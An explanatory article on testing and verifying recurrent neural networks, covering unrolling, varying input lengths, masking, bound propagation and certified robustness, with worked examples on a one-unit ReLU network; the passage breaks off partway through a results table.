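# Testing and verifying recurrent neural networks: how state and input length change the problem

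## What does a recurrent network do that a feed-forward network does not?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time, such as a sentence word by word or a recording frame by frame. After each element, it keeps a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, which it uses to process the next element. Its output therefore depends on everything it has processed so far. A feed-forward network keeps no hidden state, so it processes each input independently of earlier ones. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, list machine translation, speaker recognition and health applications among the uses of recurrent networks, and observe that almost all previous work on proving neural networks correct dealt with feed-forward networks.

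### A fixed function and a repeated update

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, defines a neural network as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each node applies a fixed function to the numbers that arrive along its arrows and passes the result on. The nodes, or neurons, usually form layers. A layer multiplies the previous layer's output vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies an activation function to every entry. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero. After training, the whole graph is one function from n numbers to m numbers, where n and m are fixed. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, are also feed-forward. They apply the same small filter at every position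 of the image, but the graph has a fixed size and no loop.

A recurrent network repeats one update:

(new state, output) = f(old state, input)

Each application of f to one element of the sequence is a time step. The state usually starts as a vector of zeros, and f has the same weights at every step. In the simplest design, which *Minimal Gated Unit for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) calls the simple RNN, f forms a weighted sum of the old state and the input, adds a bias and applies an activation function. The state holds everything the network retains from earlier inputs, so if two different input histories produce the same state, the network will respond identically to the same later inputs.

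### LSTM, GRU and state space models

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the signal that training uses to adjust the weights tends to shrink towards zero or blow up as it passes back through many steps. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, describe the two designs that became standard in response. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), from 1997, adds a second vector, the cell, and controls it with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden vector. With ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, one step is

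new cell = forget gate ⊙ old cell + input gate ⊙ candidate

new hidden vector = output gate ⊙ tanh(new cell)

The candidate is a vector of proposed new content. Its entries lie between −1 and 1 because tanh, an S-shaped function, maps any number into that range. The cell vector and the hidden vector both pass to the next step, so together they form the state in the general formula, although the literature uses "hidden state" only for the hidden vector.

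The gated recurrent unit (GRU), from 2014, makes do with one vector:

new state = (1 − z) ⊙ old state + z ⊙ candidate

Here z is the update gate, and the reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. Because the two proportions add up to 1, the new state is a weighted average of numbers between −1 and 1, and it stays in that range however long the sequence is. In an LSTM, by contrast, the forget and input gates are independent, so both can be close to 1 at once, and an entry of the cell state can then grow by almost 1 at every step. Any bound on the cell state therefore has to account for the number of steps.

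State space models are the newer family, and Mamba is its best-known line. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update of the second version, Mamba-2, as

hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + γₜ Bₜ xₜ,  yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

where xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ the state and yₜ the output. The number αₜ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state survives. Bₜ and γₜ set how the input enters the state, and Cₜ how the output reads it. The layer computes all four from the current input and none of them from the old state. For a given input, then, the new state is a linear function of the old one, which is not true of an LSTM or a GRU, whose gates themselves depend on what the network remembers. The linearity holds within one layer only. In a stack of layers, the second layer receives inputs that already depend on the state of the first, so its coefficients do too.

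The versions of Mamba differ mainly in how they change the old state before adding the new input. According to *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), each coordinate decays at its own rate in Mamba-1, all coordinates within a block (a "head") share one rate in Mamba-2, and Mamba-3 both shrinks and rotates pairs of coordinates. The Mamba-3 update also includes a term from the previous input, but it still fits the general formula if one counts that term as part of the state.

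Designers accepted the linear update for speed. An LSTM has to finish one step before it can compute the gates of the next, whereas a linear recurrence whose coefficients depend only on the inputs can be trained on all steps in parallel. But the linear update limited what these models could do. Lahoti and colleagues report that earlier linear models cannot track some simple kinds of state, such as whether a string of bits has contained an even or odd number of ones. They also report that Mamba-2 does no better than guessing on arithmetic tasks that Mamba-3 solves almost perfectly. Recurrent layers are nevertheless widely used again. Lahoti and colleagues name several large language models that mix them with the attention layers of the transformer, the architecture that displaced LSTMs and GRUs after 2017.

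### One unit, four steps

Jacoby and colleagues explain recurrence with a network small enough to run by hand. It has one ReLU unit, whose value serves both as the output and as the state for the next step:

new state = max(0, old state + input), output = new state

They feed it the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3, starting from state 0.

| Time step | Old state | Input | New state and output |
|---|---|---|---|
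| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

At step 3, the input −1 gives the output max(0, 2 − 1) = 1 because the state is 2. At the very start, when the state is 0, the same input gives max(0, 0 − 1) = 0. The output therefore depends on the earlier inputs as well as the current one. A test case for a feed-forward network can be a single input, but a test case for a recurrent network must be either a whole sequence from the starting state or an input together with a state.

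The order of the inputs also matters. The same four inputs in reverse, −3, −1, 1.5, 0.5, give the outputs 0, 0, 1.5 and 2, whereas the original run ended at 0. The state can also lose information permanently. After step 4 of the original run it is 0, as it was at the start, so any later outputs will be the same as if the network had not read the first four inputs.

### What testing and verification ask of a feed-forward network

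Testing means running a network on chosen inputs and looking for wrong outputs. It is comparatively cheap and works on large networks, but as Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, stress, it gives up any provable guarantee. A tester needs a way to tell a right output from a wrong one and some idea of when to stop. In ordinary software, coverage serves the second purpose: a tester can count how many statements of the program the tests have executed, and go on until few remain. *DeepXplore* (2017) carried the idea over to neural networks under the name of neuron coverage. For a set of tests T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t,

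neuron coverage = (number of neurons n in N for which some test x in T gives out(n, x) > t) / (number of neurons in N)

where out(n, x) is the value of neuron n on input x. In the paper's small example, a picture of a red car pushes five of eight neurons above the threshold 0, for a coverage of 5/8 = 0.625. (The formula as printed there asks for neurons that *all* tests activate. The surrounding text and the algorithm make plain that one test is enough, which is also how *RobOT* (2021) words the definition.)

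To detect wrong outputs without labelling inputs by hand, *DeepXplore* compares several networks trained for the same task. The search starts from an input that all of them classify alike and follows the gradient in small steps until one network disagrees with the rest, which means that at least one network is wrong. At the same time, the search tries to push a neuron that no test has activated so far over the threshold.

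Later criteria are finer. Some divide each neuron's range of values into sections and count how many the tests reach, while others look at pairs of inputs and at how a change in one layer affects the next. Researchers dispute whether a high score means much, even for feed-forward networks. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cautions that high coverage does not show that a testing method is effective, and cites earlier doubts that neuron coverage is a sensible target for generating tests. The toy network gives some reason for this doubt, because its only neuron becomes active on the single input 0.5, so coverage is complete after one step.

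Verification means proving that a network has a desired property. The problem is usually written as a query ⟨P, N, Q⟩, where N now denotes the network, P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the output. The query is whether some input x satisfies P and has an output N(x) that satisfies Q. Q describes the *bad* outcome, so the desired property holds exactly when no such input exists. If one does exist, a complete verifier returns it as a counterexample.

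Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with a feed-forward network that computes ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). Suppose its output should stay below 20 whenever x is at most 5. The query is then whether any x ≤ 5 gives an output of 20 or more. The property is false because x = −10 gives 2·10 = 20, but testing only positive inputs would not have shown this. Albarghouthi takes a more serious example from the verification literature, in which a network steers an aircraft away from intruders by picking the action with the lowest score. When the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and far slower than the aircraft, the score for doing nothing should be below 1,500. P describes that situation, and Q describes scores of 1,500 and above.

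For networks built from ReLU units, with P and Q made up of linear inequalities, answering such queries is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but the problem is at least as hard as any other with that property, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. Katz and colleagues announced this result in 2017. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found gaps in the proof and closed them. Their version shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, giving zero. Once the active units are fixed, only a system of linear inequalities remains, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, but k units allow up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive units.

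The other half of the proof shows that a verifier could be used to solve 3SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem. If three inputs are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 0 when all three are 0 and 1 otherwise, which is the logical "or". A network can add up many such clauses, and checking whether the sum can reach the number of clauses then amounts to solving 3SAT. Because the inputs are real numbers, the construction also has to force them to behave like 0 and 1, and the earlier argument made a mistake here too. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Their result covers activation functions made of straight pieces, like ReLU, but not the smooth curves in the gates of an LSTM or GRU.

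### State, length and shared weights

What changes for a recurrent network is easiest to see one property at a time.

A query about a feed-forward network needs only a condition P on the input, which the person asking writes down. For one step of a recurrent network, the condition must also cover the old state. The tester cannot choose this part freely, because the weights and the allowed inputs determine which states can occur, called the reachable states. In the toy network no negative state is reachable, so a tester who set the state to −2 by hand and found a strange output would have found a case that never occurs in use. Overestimating the set of reachable states produces false alarms like this one, and underestimating it makes the tester miss real faults.

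A recurrent network can also take inputs of any length, and Albarghouthi describes it as an infinite family of acyclic graphs, one for each length. The length of a given sentence is known before the network runs, so one can build the matching graph by copying the network once per word, which is called unrolling. A claim about *all* sentences, however, covers every graph in the family. Jacoby and colleagues therefore add a fourth item to the query, a maximum number of time steps T_max, which can change the answer. In their example, the toy network's inputs lie between −3 and 3, so its state can rise by at most 3 per step. Within five steps the output cannot exceed 15, so it cannot reach 16. With six steps it can, because six inputs of 3 give 18.

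A recurrent network also reuses the same weights at every step. Convolutional networks reuse weights too, but they apply them to different parts of the image in parallel, whereas in a recurrent network each use feeds the next, so a small feature of a single step can have a large effect over a long run. Suppose the toy network multiplied its old state by some number w before adding the input, with inputs again no larger than 3. For w = 1, the largest possible state grows by 3 at each step. For w = 2, it reaches 93 after five steps and roughly doubles with every step after that. For w = 1/2, it always stays below 6. We can prove this last bound without choosing a run length. If the old state is below 6, the new one is below 6/2 + 3 = 6, and the same holds at the next step because the weights are the same.

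## When does unrolling work, and why does it fail when input length varies?

Tools for verifying feed-forward networks cannot handle a recurrent network directly, because its computation contains a loop. Unrolling removes the loop by writing out each time step as a separate copy of the network. Training recurrent networks usually relies on unrolling too, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) points out, because the error signal must travel back through every step. For verification, unrolling works when the number of steps is known in advance, but it fails when the property must hold for inputs of any length.

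### Copying the network step by step

The toy network, with its rule new state = max(0, old state + input), is small enough to unroll by hand. For four steps, make four copies of its ReLU unit and give each copy its own input. Then connect the output of the first copy to the second, where it takes the place of the old state. Connect the second to the third and the third to the fourth in the same way. These connections keep the weight of the original loop, which is 1 here. The first copy has no predecessor, so it receives the starting state, 0, as a constant. The four inputs are now four input neurons of a single feed-forward network, which computes

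N₄(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = max(0, max(0, max(0, max(0, x₁) + x₂) + x₃) + x₄)

On the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3, the nested maxima from innermost to outermost are 0.5, 2, 1 and 0, the same as the states of the recurrent run. A sequence of k elements with m numbers each becomes a single vector of k·m numbers. The unrolled network can have an output at every copy or only at the last, depending on which outputs matter.

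Induction shows that the unrolled network computes exactly the same hidden states as the original RNN. The first copy applies the update f to the starting state and x₁, so it produces the first hidden state. If copy t produces the t-th hidden state, then copy t + 1 applies the same f, with the same weights, to that state and the next input, so it produces the next hidden state. The proof does not require ReLU units, so LSTM, GRU and Mamba layers unroll in the same way. However, many verifiers accept only ReLU units, so they cannot handle an unrolled LSTM, whose gates involve smooth functions and products.

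A query about sequences of exactly k elements therefore has the same answer for the recurrent network and for its unrolled version, and any counterexample for one is a counterexample for the other. However, the unrolled version has k times as many neurons because it contains k copies of the network.

### A verifier for agents with memory

In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) turned this equivalence into the first verification method for recurrent networks, which they applied to networks that control an agent. At each step, the agent observes its environment, the network computes an action from all observations so far, and the environment moves to a new state. The network uses only ReLU units, and linear constraints describe the environment. A typical question is whether a cart on a track will be within 10 units of the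 start after 5 steps.

They unroll the network in two ways, which differ in how they carry later inputs forward. In the "input on start" version, the first layer multiplies all the inputs by the input weights, and each layer passes on the results that later layers will use. In the "input on demand" version, each layer multiplies only the input for its own step and passes on the remaining raw inputs. Both versions compute the same function, but carrying a result forward takes one node per hidden unit, while carrying a raw input takes one per input neuron. In the paper's example, with four steps, two inputs per step and three hidden units, the first layer has 4·3 = 12 nodes under input on start and 3 + 3·2 = 9 under input on demand.

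The formal definitions specify the weights of each layer but not which nodes apply the ReLU function. For the unrolling to be exact, the nodes that carry waiting values must not apply it, because it would turn negative values into zero. With the inputs 2 and −1, the toy network ends at max(0, 2 − 1) = 1, but if a ReLU node had carried the −1, the result would be 2. In the accompanying description, waiting values pass on unchanged, so the nodes that carry them cannot apply ReLU.

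The verification procedure translates the whole system into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Each ReLU unit gets a variable that is 0 when the unit is inactive and 1 when it is active. To check that a condition C holds after k steps, the procedure collects the constraints for the starting states and for every step of the network and the environment, and adds the negation of C. A solution is a complete run that violates C. If the solver shows that no solution exists, C is proven. The network computes each action from the full history, so the program contains one unrolled network for the first action, a longer one for the second, and so on.

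The procedure also handles properties of the form "C₂ holds within k steps, and C₁ holds until then". At each step, it discards the runs that have reached C₂. If none are left, the property is true. If a remaining run violates C₁, the property is false. Otherwise, the procedure moves on to the next step. If any run has not reached C₂ after k steps, the property is false. Akintunde and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete for properties that refer to a bounded number of steps, meaning that it answers "true" exactly when the system has the property.

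They tested their tool, RNSVerify, on a simulated pendulum that an agent has to keep upright. The agent's network had 16 hidden units and read the pendulum's angle and angular velocity at each step, and it could push with a force of −1 or 1. The pendulum started upright or leaning up to π/64 (about 3 degrees) to the right, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.3. The property was that after n steps the pendulum leans less than ε to the left. They checked it for n from 1 to 8 and for four values of ε, on a laptop processor with 4 GB of memory. For ε = π/10, the sizes and solving times were:

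| Steps n | Variables, input on start | Variables, input on demand | Time, input on start | Time, input on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 | 0.056 s | 0.004 s |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 2.578 s | 2.176 s |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 54.30 s | 31.93 s |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693.2 s | 0.689 s |

Query times do not rise steadily with n. With input on demand, the seven-step query took 32 seconds, but the eight-step query took less than one second. The paper states that input on demand was faster in all cases, but its measurements include five exceptions at two and three steps. From four steps on, input on demand was always faster.

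One of the false results shows how an exact method can help find faults in an agent's training. For n = 3 and ε = π/70, the tool returned a run in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the agent keeps pushing it in the same direction until the angle reaches −0.046, just past the limit of about −0.045. The agent does nothing to correct the fall, which points to a fault in its training.

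Although the method is described as complete, its proofs have two limits. The pendulum's equations are nonlinear, so Akintunde and colleagues approximated them with a ReLU network, and the guarantee holds only for that approximation. The property also covers only step n, so a proof for n = 8 does not rule out that the pendulum leaned too far at step 5 and then swung back.

### A different network for every length

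Unrolling a recurrent network requires choosing an input length k first. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a recurrent network as a function on all non-empty finite sequences. The unrolled network Nₖ computes this function only for sequences of length k, so proving a property for N₅ does not prove it for N₆.

For inputs between −3 and 3, the toy network's output should stay below 16. A verifier will correctly report that this property holds for N₁ to N₅, but six inputs of 3 bring the output of N₆ to 18. Checking N₅ can't reveal this violation because N₅ accepts only five inputs.

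Checking a few more lengths would have exposed this failure, but no fixed number of extra checks is enough in general. The toy network's maximum output is 3k at step k and 3k + 3 at step k + 1, so for any k, a limit of 3k + 1 holds through step k and can be exceeded at the next step. With a limit of 3,001, every check up to length 1,000 succeeds and the check at length 1,001 fails. The network has only one unit whatever the limit, so even a very small network can have faults that appear only on long inputs.

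Successful checks also don't show whether the property will fail at a longer length. The variant of the toy network that halves its old state never reaches 6, so it satisfies the property "below 16" at every length, while the original satisfies it only up to length 5. A verifier that reports only whether the property holds at each length will give the same results for both networks at lengths 1 to 5. To tell them apart, we have to reason about what one step does to a whole range of states, as in the earlier proof for the variant. That proof used an inductive invariant, as do methods that prove properties for all lengths.

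*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) sets out which claims about endless runs can be settled by examining runs of limited length. If the claim is that something *always* holds, such as "the output is always below 16", one violation in a limited run refutes it for good, but limited runs cannot prove it. Checking every run up to a limited length can prove that something *eventually* happens, but cannot refute it. For example, if every run brings the pendulum upright within 20 steps, the claim that it eventually gets there is proved, but a run that fails to do so in 20 steps may still succeed later. Safety properties are usually of the "always" kind, so unrolling alone can find violations but cannot rule them out for all time.

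### What a proof at length k covers

A proof about N_k often covers more than sequences of exactly k elements, depending on which outputs the property constrains. Bollig distinguishes two uses of a recurrent network. In one, the network gives an output for each element of the sequence, as a controller does when it picks an action at every step. In the other, only the output after the last element counts, as when a spam filter scores an email after reading all of it.

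A proof at length k also covers every shorter sequence if the property constrains the output at every step, the network reads only forwards, and the condition on the inputs applies to each element separately. For example, any allowed sequence of three elements can be extended to five by adding any two allowed values. Later inputs cannot affect earlier states, so the first three outputs stay the same, and the proof for five steps already covers them. For the toy network, the proof at length 5 therefore makes separate proofs for lengths 1 to 4 unnecessary.

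The condition on the inputs matters because the argument works only if the shorter sequence can be continued in some allowed way. For example, if allowed sequences must end with a full stop and contain no other, extending a finished sentence breaks the rule, so a proof about five-word sentences does not automatically apply to three-word ones.

If a property concerns only the final output, it can hold at one length and fail at a shorter one. Suppose the toy network's inputs lie between 1 and 3, and its final output should be at least 5. This holds for every sequence of length 5, because the smallest possible sum is 5, but it fails at length 4 when all four inputs are 1. The proof for length 5 therefore doesn't cover shorter sequences, and extending it to longer ones requires a further argument.

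Whether a property holds can even alternate forever as the input gets longer. Bollig describes a small probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves between states at random as it reads letters, and shows how to build a recurrent network that computes its probabilities. After the letter α followed by a number of β's, the automaton is in its accepting state with probability 1/3 if that number is even and 2/3 if it is odd, because each β swaps the two probabilities. With a threshold of one half, the network rejects α, accepts αβ, rejects αββ, and so on, so for sequences of this form the property "the network rejects the input" is true at every odd length and false at every even length.

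A property of the final output therefore needs a separate check for each input length. Jacoby and colleagues tested whether small changes to a recording could confuse a speaker recognition network. They used a separate query for each length from 2 to 20, which came to 2,850 queries across 25 recordings and six networks.

The shortcut for shorter sequences does not work for networks that read in both directions. Such a network combines a forward and a backward recurrent pass at each position, so even its first output depends on the end of the sequence. For example, we can run one copy of the toy network in each direction and add their states. With inputs between 1 and 3, the output at each position is the sum of the whole sequence plus the element at that position, since both passes count that element. At length 5, every output is therefore at least 5 + 1 = 6. At length 4, four inputs of 1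 give outputs of only 4 + 1 = 5. The property "at least 6 at every step" thus holds at length 5 but fails at length 4, even though it constrains every output.

### Padding every input to the same length

One way to handle varying input lengths is to choose a maximum length K, pad every shorter input to K with filler elements, and verify the single network N_K. Whether this works depends on how the filler affects the state.

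Padding an input sequence with zeros usually changes the network's state. In the networks that Akintunde and colleagues define, the new state is ReLU(W·old state + V·input), where W and V are matrices of weights. When the input is zero, V·input is zero, but the network still multiplies the old state by W. The original toy network keeps its state unchanged because it multiplies it by 1, but the variant that halves its state does not. On the inputs 3 and 2, the variant's states are 3 and 3.5. If we pad the sequence to five elements with three zeros, the next states are 1.75, 0.875 and 0.4375, so the final output is 0.4375 instead of 3.5. A proof about the output on the padded input would therefore not cover the output on the original input.

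Placing the zeros before the input avoids the problem in this simple design, because the state starts at zero and a zero input leaves it there. But most recurrent networks add a bias at each step, and a positive bias moves the state away from zero before the real input begins. In a GRU, for example, when the input and the old state are both zero, the candidate state is tanh of the bias, which is generally not zero.

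Masking deals with this properly. Each copy receives an extra input m, which is 1 for a real element and 0 for filler, and its update becomes

new state = m · f(old state, input) + (1 − m) · old state

When m is 0, the copy passes the old state on unchanged. In the example above, the state stays at 3.5 through all three padding steps. An unrolled network with K masked copies can therefore represent every length from 1 to K exactly, even if the property concerns only the final output. A verifier can check each length separately with the masks fixed, or treat the masks as 0-or-1 variables in a mixed-integer program and check all the lengths in one query. Masking also works for networks that read in both directions, since the backward pass can skip the padding at the end of the input.

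Masking extends a proof from one length to every length up to K, but the unrolled network still cannot take longer inputs. With five masked copies, for example, the toy network satisfies the property "below 16" at every length from 1 to 5, but six inputs of 3 produce 18. Truncating longer inputs to K elements helps only if the system in use truncates them the same way.

### Inserting and deleting elements

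Much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns robustness, meaning that small changes to an input should not change the answer. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) describes the standard form of this problem for recurrent networks. Each element of an original sequence of fixed length T may vary within a small range around its original value. Every sequence in the resulting set has exactly T elements, so a network unrolled for T steps can process all of them, but the set excludes any change that adds or removes an element.

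Such changes are common in text, where people leave out letters and repeat words. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) presents a language for describing changes to text, including insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps. Substitutions and swaps keep the length the same, so a verifier can use the same unrolled network, but insertions and deletions change the length, so it needs a different one.

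*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) describes an experiment in which an LSTM read between 3 and 10 words and had to decide whether the first and last were the same, which forced it to remember the first word to the end. The allowed changes replaced any or all of the words in between with any words in the vocabulary. After training on 4,000 examples with a method that bounds the effect of all such replacements, the network reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test examples, meaning that it answered each one correctly and provably kept its answer under every allowed replacement. Deleting or adding a middle word also leaves the correct answer unchanged, but the certificate for a ten-word sequence does not cover the nine-word or eleven-word version.

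Widening the input ranges does not make a proof at one length hold at other lengths. In the toy example, the proof at length 5 covers all element values from −3 to 3, a much wider range than a robustness test normally uses. But adding another 3 to a sequence of five 3s raises the output from 15 to 18 and breaks the property. Deleting an element can also produce large differences when the sequences are compared position by position. Removing the first element of 3, −3, 3, −3, 3 leaves −3, 3, −3, 3, which differs from the original by 6 in each of its four positions.

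Masking can also handle a limited number of insertions and deletions. Setting the mask of a middle element to 0 has the same effect as deleting it, and an unrolled network with a spare copy has room for an insertion. To allow one insertion or deletion in a sequence of n elements, a verifier has to cover lengths from n − 1 to n + 1 and every position where the edit could occur. The number of cases grows quickly if several edits are possible, but it remains finite as long as the number of insertions is limited.

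### When a length bound is legitimate

Some systems limit the input length, so a proof up to that limit is enough. For example, a monitor may classify the latest 50 sensor readings and restart from the zero state for each new window. Its network never runs for more than 50 steps, so a proof for 50 steps covers everything the network will do on allowed readings.

This depends on resetting the hidden state between windows. If the monitor keeps its state, the second window starts from a state that the proof did not include, and the network is in effect processing one long sequence. Suppose the toy network handles its inputs in windows of five without a reset. After five 3s its state is 15, and the first 3 of the next window takes it to 18. Either the monitor has to reset the state to zero at each boundary, or the proof has to start from every state in which a window can end.

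Control tasks may also have a hard limit on their length. *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, part of the Farama Foundation's documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks, distinguishes tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, tasks that must end but may do so at any step, and continuing tasks, such as some process control, that never end. Only the first kind limits the length by itself. A task that ends when the agent reaches its goal does not, because a poor agent may take arbitrarily long.

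The same page describes time limits that developers impose from outside, for reasons such as processing runs in batches. These limits are a less reliable basis for a proof because they belong to the simulation, and a real device may run for longer. They can also change between versions of a task. According to EnvPool's *Classic Control*, the first version of a popular task in which an agent balances a pole on a cart stops after 200 steps, and the second stops after 500. A proof for all 200 steps of the first version therefore covers less than half of a full run of the second.

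Even when a task has a legitimate step limit, the proof must cover every step up to it. The Farama Foundation's current version of the pendulum task has a limit of 200 steps, and a run can start at any angle with an angular velocity between −1 and 1. Akintunde and colleagues checked up to 8 steps, or 4% of such a run, from about a thousandth of the current range of starting states. Their method would also be exact at 200 steps if a solver could finish the calculation.

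## Why is an unrolled network hard to verify even at a fixed length?

Fixing the length makes the problem finite, but the unrolled network grows with every step, and so does the number of cases that an exact verifier may have to search. The exact method of Akintunde and colleagues needed more than eleven minutes for one eight-step query about a network with 16 hidden units. Approximate bounds avoid most of this search, but their errors accumulate from step to step.

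### The number of cases

Unrolling a network with n hidden units for t steps adds (t − 1)·n nodes, as Jacoby and colleagues count them, so 10 units over 20 steps become 200. That is a small network by current standards, but n ReLU units over t steps allow up to 2ⁿᵗ combinations of active and inactive units. In this example there are up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 10⁴³ years to check them all. Doubling the number of steps squares this maximum, and Jacoby and colleagues note that sequences in real applications can have hundreds of steps.

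These figures describe the worst case. If the toy network's inputs lie between 1 and 3, its unit is active at every step, so only one combination is possible at any length. If they lie between −3 and 3, all 2ᵏ combinations can occur, because an input of 0.1 always makes the unit active and an input of −3 makes it inactive whenever the state is at most 3. Over twenty steps, this single unit then allows more than a million combinations.

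A verifier still does not have to check the combinations one by one. The toy network's state rises by at most 3 per step, which is enough to prove that it stays below 16 within five steps for all 32 combinations. Practical verifiers therefore depend heavily on bounds like this, and how much they can prove depends on how tight the bounds are.

### Bounds that widen at every step

An over-approximation replaces the set of possible states with a larger set that is easier to describe. If the property holds throughout the larger set, it holds for the network. If it fails somewhere in that set, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never reach the failing state. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* classifies these relaxation-based methods as one of three families, along with reachability-based and optimization-based methods.

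The simplest over-approximation gives each number in the state its own lower and upper limit. A network without any activation function is enough to show how badly this can go. Suppose the state is a pair (x, y), and each step rotates it by 45 degrees:

new x = (x − y)/√2,  new y = (x + y)/√2

Both numbers start anywhere between −1 and 1. A rotation never changes a point's distance from the origin, and the farthest starting points, the corners of the square, are √2 away. No coordinate can therefore exceed √2, or about 1.41, at any step. Interval bounds grow by a factor of √2 every time:

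| Step | Largest value a coordinate really takes | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 32 |

The first step still gives the exact range of each coordinate. The real states form a diamond, in which y must be 0 when x is √2. But the intervals record the ranges of x and y separately, so they also include the impossible point (√2, √2), which the next rotation carries to (0, 2). Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. From the third step on, the intervals are too wide to prove even that every coordinate stays at or below 2.

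Composing the steps before taking bounds removes the error. Call the starting values a and b. After one step the state is ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), and after two it is (−b, a), whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1 because a and b do. Ten steps rotate the state by 450 degrees, which is equivalent to 90, so the state is again (−b, a) and the bound is 1 instead of 32. This works for any sequence of linear steps.

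Activation functions bring approximation error back, because a linear formula cannot follow a curve exactly. The usual remedy is to enclose the curve between two straight lines and carry the space between them along as an extra unknown. A one-step example by Du, Ji and colleagues, in *Cert-RNN*, from 2021, shows the size of the effect. One hidden unit applies tanh to a number between −4 and 0. The two lines have slope 0.25 and lie 0.54 apart, and between them they allow outputs from −1.54 to 0, although tanh never goes below −1. (The printed example gives −1.27 to 0.27, because it leaves out the midpoint between the lines. The same slip puts the second output between 0.99 and 1.37, when its value on the unchanged input is about 1.995. With the midpoint restored, that range is 1.76 to 2.14, and the example's conclusion, that the second output always exceeds the first, still holds.)

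In a recurrent network, this slack becomes part of the next step's input. The recurrent weights may enlarge it, and a wider input range forces the next pair of lines further apart. As a result, fast methods based on linear bounds often fail to certify inputs that are robust, as Lin and Hong (2026) describe in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*.

### Gates multiply two curves

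A ReLU unit is comparatively easy to bound because it is exactly linear on each side of zero, so splitting its input range there removes the approximation error. LSTM gates have no such split. Two of the three products in each LSTM unit's update, the input gate times the candidate and the output gate times the tanh of the new cell value, have the form σ(x)·tanh(y). Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Since both x and y vary, each product is a surface over a rectangle, and a verifier has to enclose it between two planes instead of two lines.

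The surface is twisted, so no pair of planes fits it closely. Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. The product is 0.557 at the corner (1, 1) and −0.205 at the opposite corner (−1, −1). A plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at two opposite corners, so any plane above the surface must be at least (0.557 − 0.205)/2 = 0.176 high at the centre. At the other two corners the product is 0.205 and −0.557, so any plane below the surface must be at −0.176 or lower at the centre. The true value there is 0, but even the best planes leave a gap of at least 0.35. Cutting the square into four smaller ones narrows the gap, though no amount of cutting reduces it to zero. For the smaller square where x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the same argument gives a minimum gap of 0.088.

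Simple formulas give the best lines for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh alone. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains that no such formula gives the best planes for the products, so a verifier has to search for each plane numerically or accept a worse one. An LSTM with 32 units and 14 steps contains 32 · 14 · 3 = 1,344 products and needs two planes for each, or 2,688 in total.

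### POPQORN and the effect of length

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) was the first method with guarantees for LSTMs and GRUs. It allows every number in the input to change by at most ε and looks for the certified radius, the largest ε at which the network provably keeps its answer. For a trial value of ε, the method works out the range of every gate and finds bounding planes by gradient descent. It then substitutes these bounds backwards from the output, step by step, until it has a linear function of the inputs. The trial succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct class is at least the highest possible score of every other class. A binary search then tries a larger or smaller ε, and the method has to compute the planes again each time because the ranges depend on ε.

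Ko and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They cut each image into 4, 7 or 14 slices, which the network reads one after another. (Their tables count "layers", but these are time steps.) They also attacked each network, searching for a small change that does alter the answer. The smallest harmful change must lie between the two figures, since the certificate rules out anything smaller and the attack exhibits an example. For networks with 32 hidden units, the averages were:

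| Network | Steps | Certified radius | Size of successful attack | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13.5 |
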